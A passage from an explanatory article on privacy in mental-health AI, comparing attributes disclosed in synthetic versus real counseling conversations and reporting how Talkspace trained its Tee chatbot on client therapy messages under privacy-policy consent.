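Wang and colleagues compared their conversations with HOPE, a collection of real counseling transcripts from public videos. The number of attributes disclosed was nearly identical, at 9.03 per synthetic conversation and 9.11 per real one, but the attributes themselves were different.

| Attribute | Synthetic conversations revealing it | HOPE conversations revealing it |
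|---|---|---|
| Mental health condition, past or present | 98% | 58% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The simulated users talked mainly about symptoms, while real clients revealed more about who they were, often by accident. The researchers conclude that their study probably overstates how much real users expose about their mental health and understates how much they expose about their background. People are easiest to recognize from background details, so the risk of identification may be higher than the synthetic conversations suggest.

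The simulated users were also emotionally flat. The researchers used a dictionary of word scores, as in the earlier comparison with RealCBT, to measure how much pleasantness, agitation and sense of control varied across each client's messages. All three varied far less in the synthetic conversations, with effect sizes of 0.92 for agitation and 0.89 for control. Average agitation was about the same, so comparing only averages would not have shown the difference.

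Message length may exaggerate this result. Software averaged the word scores within each message, so a one-word reply such as "terrible" can have an extreme score. Real clients wrote or spoke shorter messages, so their scores would vary more even if their emotions did not. Message length probably doesn't account for such large differences, especially since other researchers have found that synthetic speakers vary too little. But the simulated users were chatting with software, while the clients in HOPE were talking to a human professional, and people may express less emotion to a chatbot.

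The flat emotion of synthetic conversations matters less for measuring privacy than their mix of client attributes. Synthetic conversations also have a clear advantage here because the researchers know the correct answers. HOPE has no client profiles, so nobody can check what a model infers from it.

### Training on real therapy sessions

Some companies don't need synthetic sessions because they already store real ones. Talkspace is an American company that connects clients with therapists online. In *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, the journalist Annie Gilbertson tells Hepburn that clients can use video but mainly send text messages. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* reports that Talkspace's chief executive told investors the company had gathered 140 million messages containing 8 billion words.

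Talkspace used its data to build a chatbot called Tee, which it launched in June 2026. According to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce article, the training data included about 450 million items, such as diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Talkspace describes Tee as a guide rather than a therapist, and passes conversations to a human clinician if they show signs of serious risk.

Talkspace says it anonymized the data and that clients had consented to share it. Proof News found that this consent comes through the privacy policy, which allows the company to use communications to "develop new products." The policy tells people who are uncomfortable with how their information is used not to use the service. Residents of the European Union can opt out of some uses. Americans don't have that option, but they can ask the company to delete their data.

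Clients who click "agree" have formally consented, but many will not have read the policy, and some are in distress when they sign up. Refusing also means giving up the therapy. In ordinary treatment, a therapist is supposed to explain what the client is agreeing to, but therapists on the platform may not know themselves. One told Proof News that she was shocked to learn how much information the company held.

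That therapist's client was a nurse practitioner who had sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination. The employer had provided Talkspace as a benefit, and its lawyers subpoenaed her messages to the therapist. Talkspace says that it did not produce the transcript and that only the client could have disclosed it at the time. Training a chatbot did not cause this disclosure, which could have happened on any platform that keeps messages. But training gives a company a reason to keep every word, while a traditional therapist might write only a few sentences after a session.

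HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows companies to share health data once they have removed identifying details such as names. But a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy campaign group, told Proof News that others can easily work out who such data describes. Wang and colleagues recovered about a third of a profile from a single conversation, and months of messages would probably reveal more.

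More companies may soon hold this kind of data. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record sessions, which worries patients and practitioners. A client who agrees to a recording so that the therapist can take fewer notes hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train AI on it.

The caregivers whose sessions were used in MentalChat16K signed consent forms for a clinical trial, and the dataset's developers removed identifying details by hand. According to the paper, the research group that ran the trial gave permission to publish the rewritten sessions. The paper doesn't say whether the caregivers had agreed to a public dataset for training chatbots.

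Neither the Proof News investigation nor the Chamber of Commerce article reports a test of whether real sessions made Tee better than a model trained on synthetic ones. Such a test would help clients decide whether to share their sessions. A platform could then ask for consent to treatment and consent to training separately, so that clients could refuse to have their messages used for training and still see a therapist.
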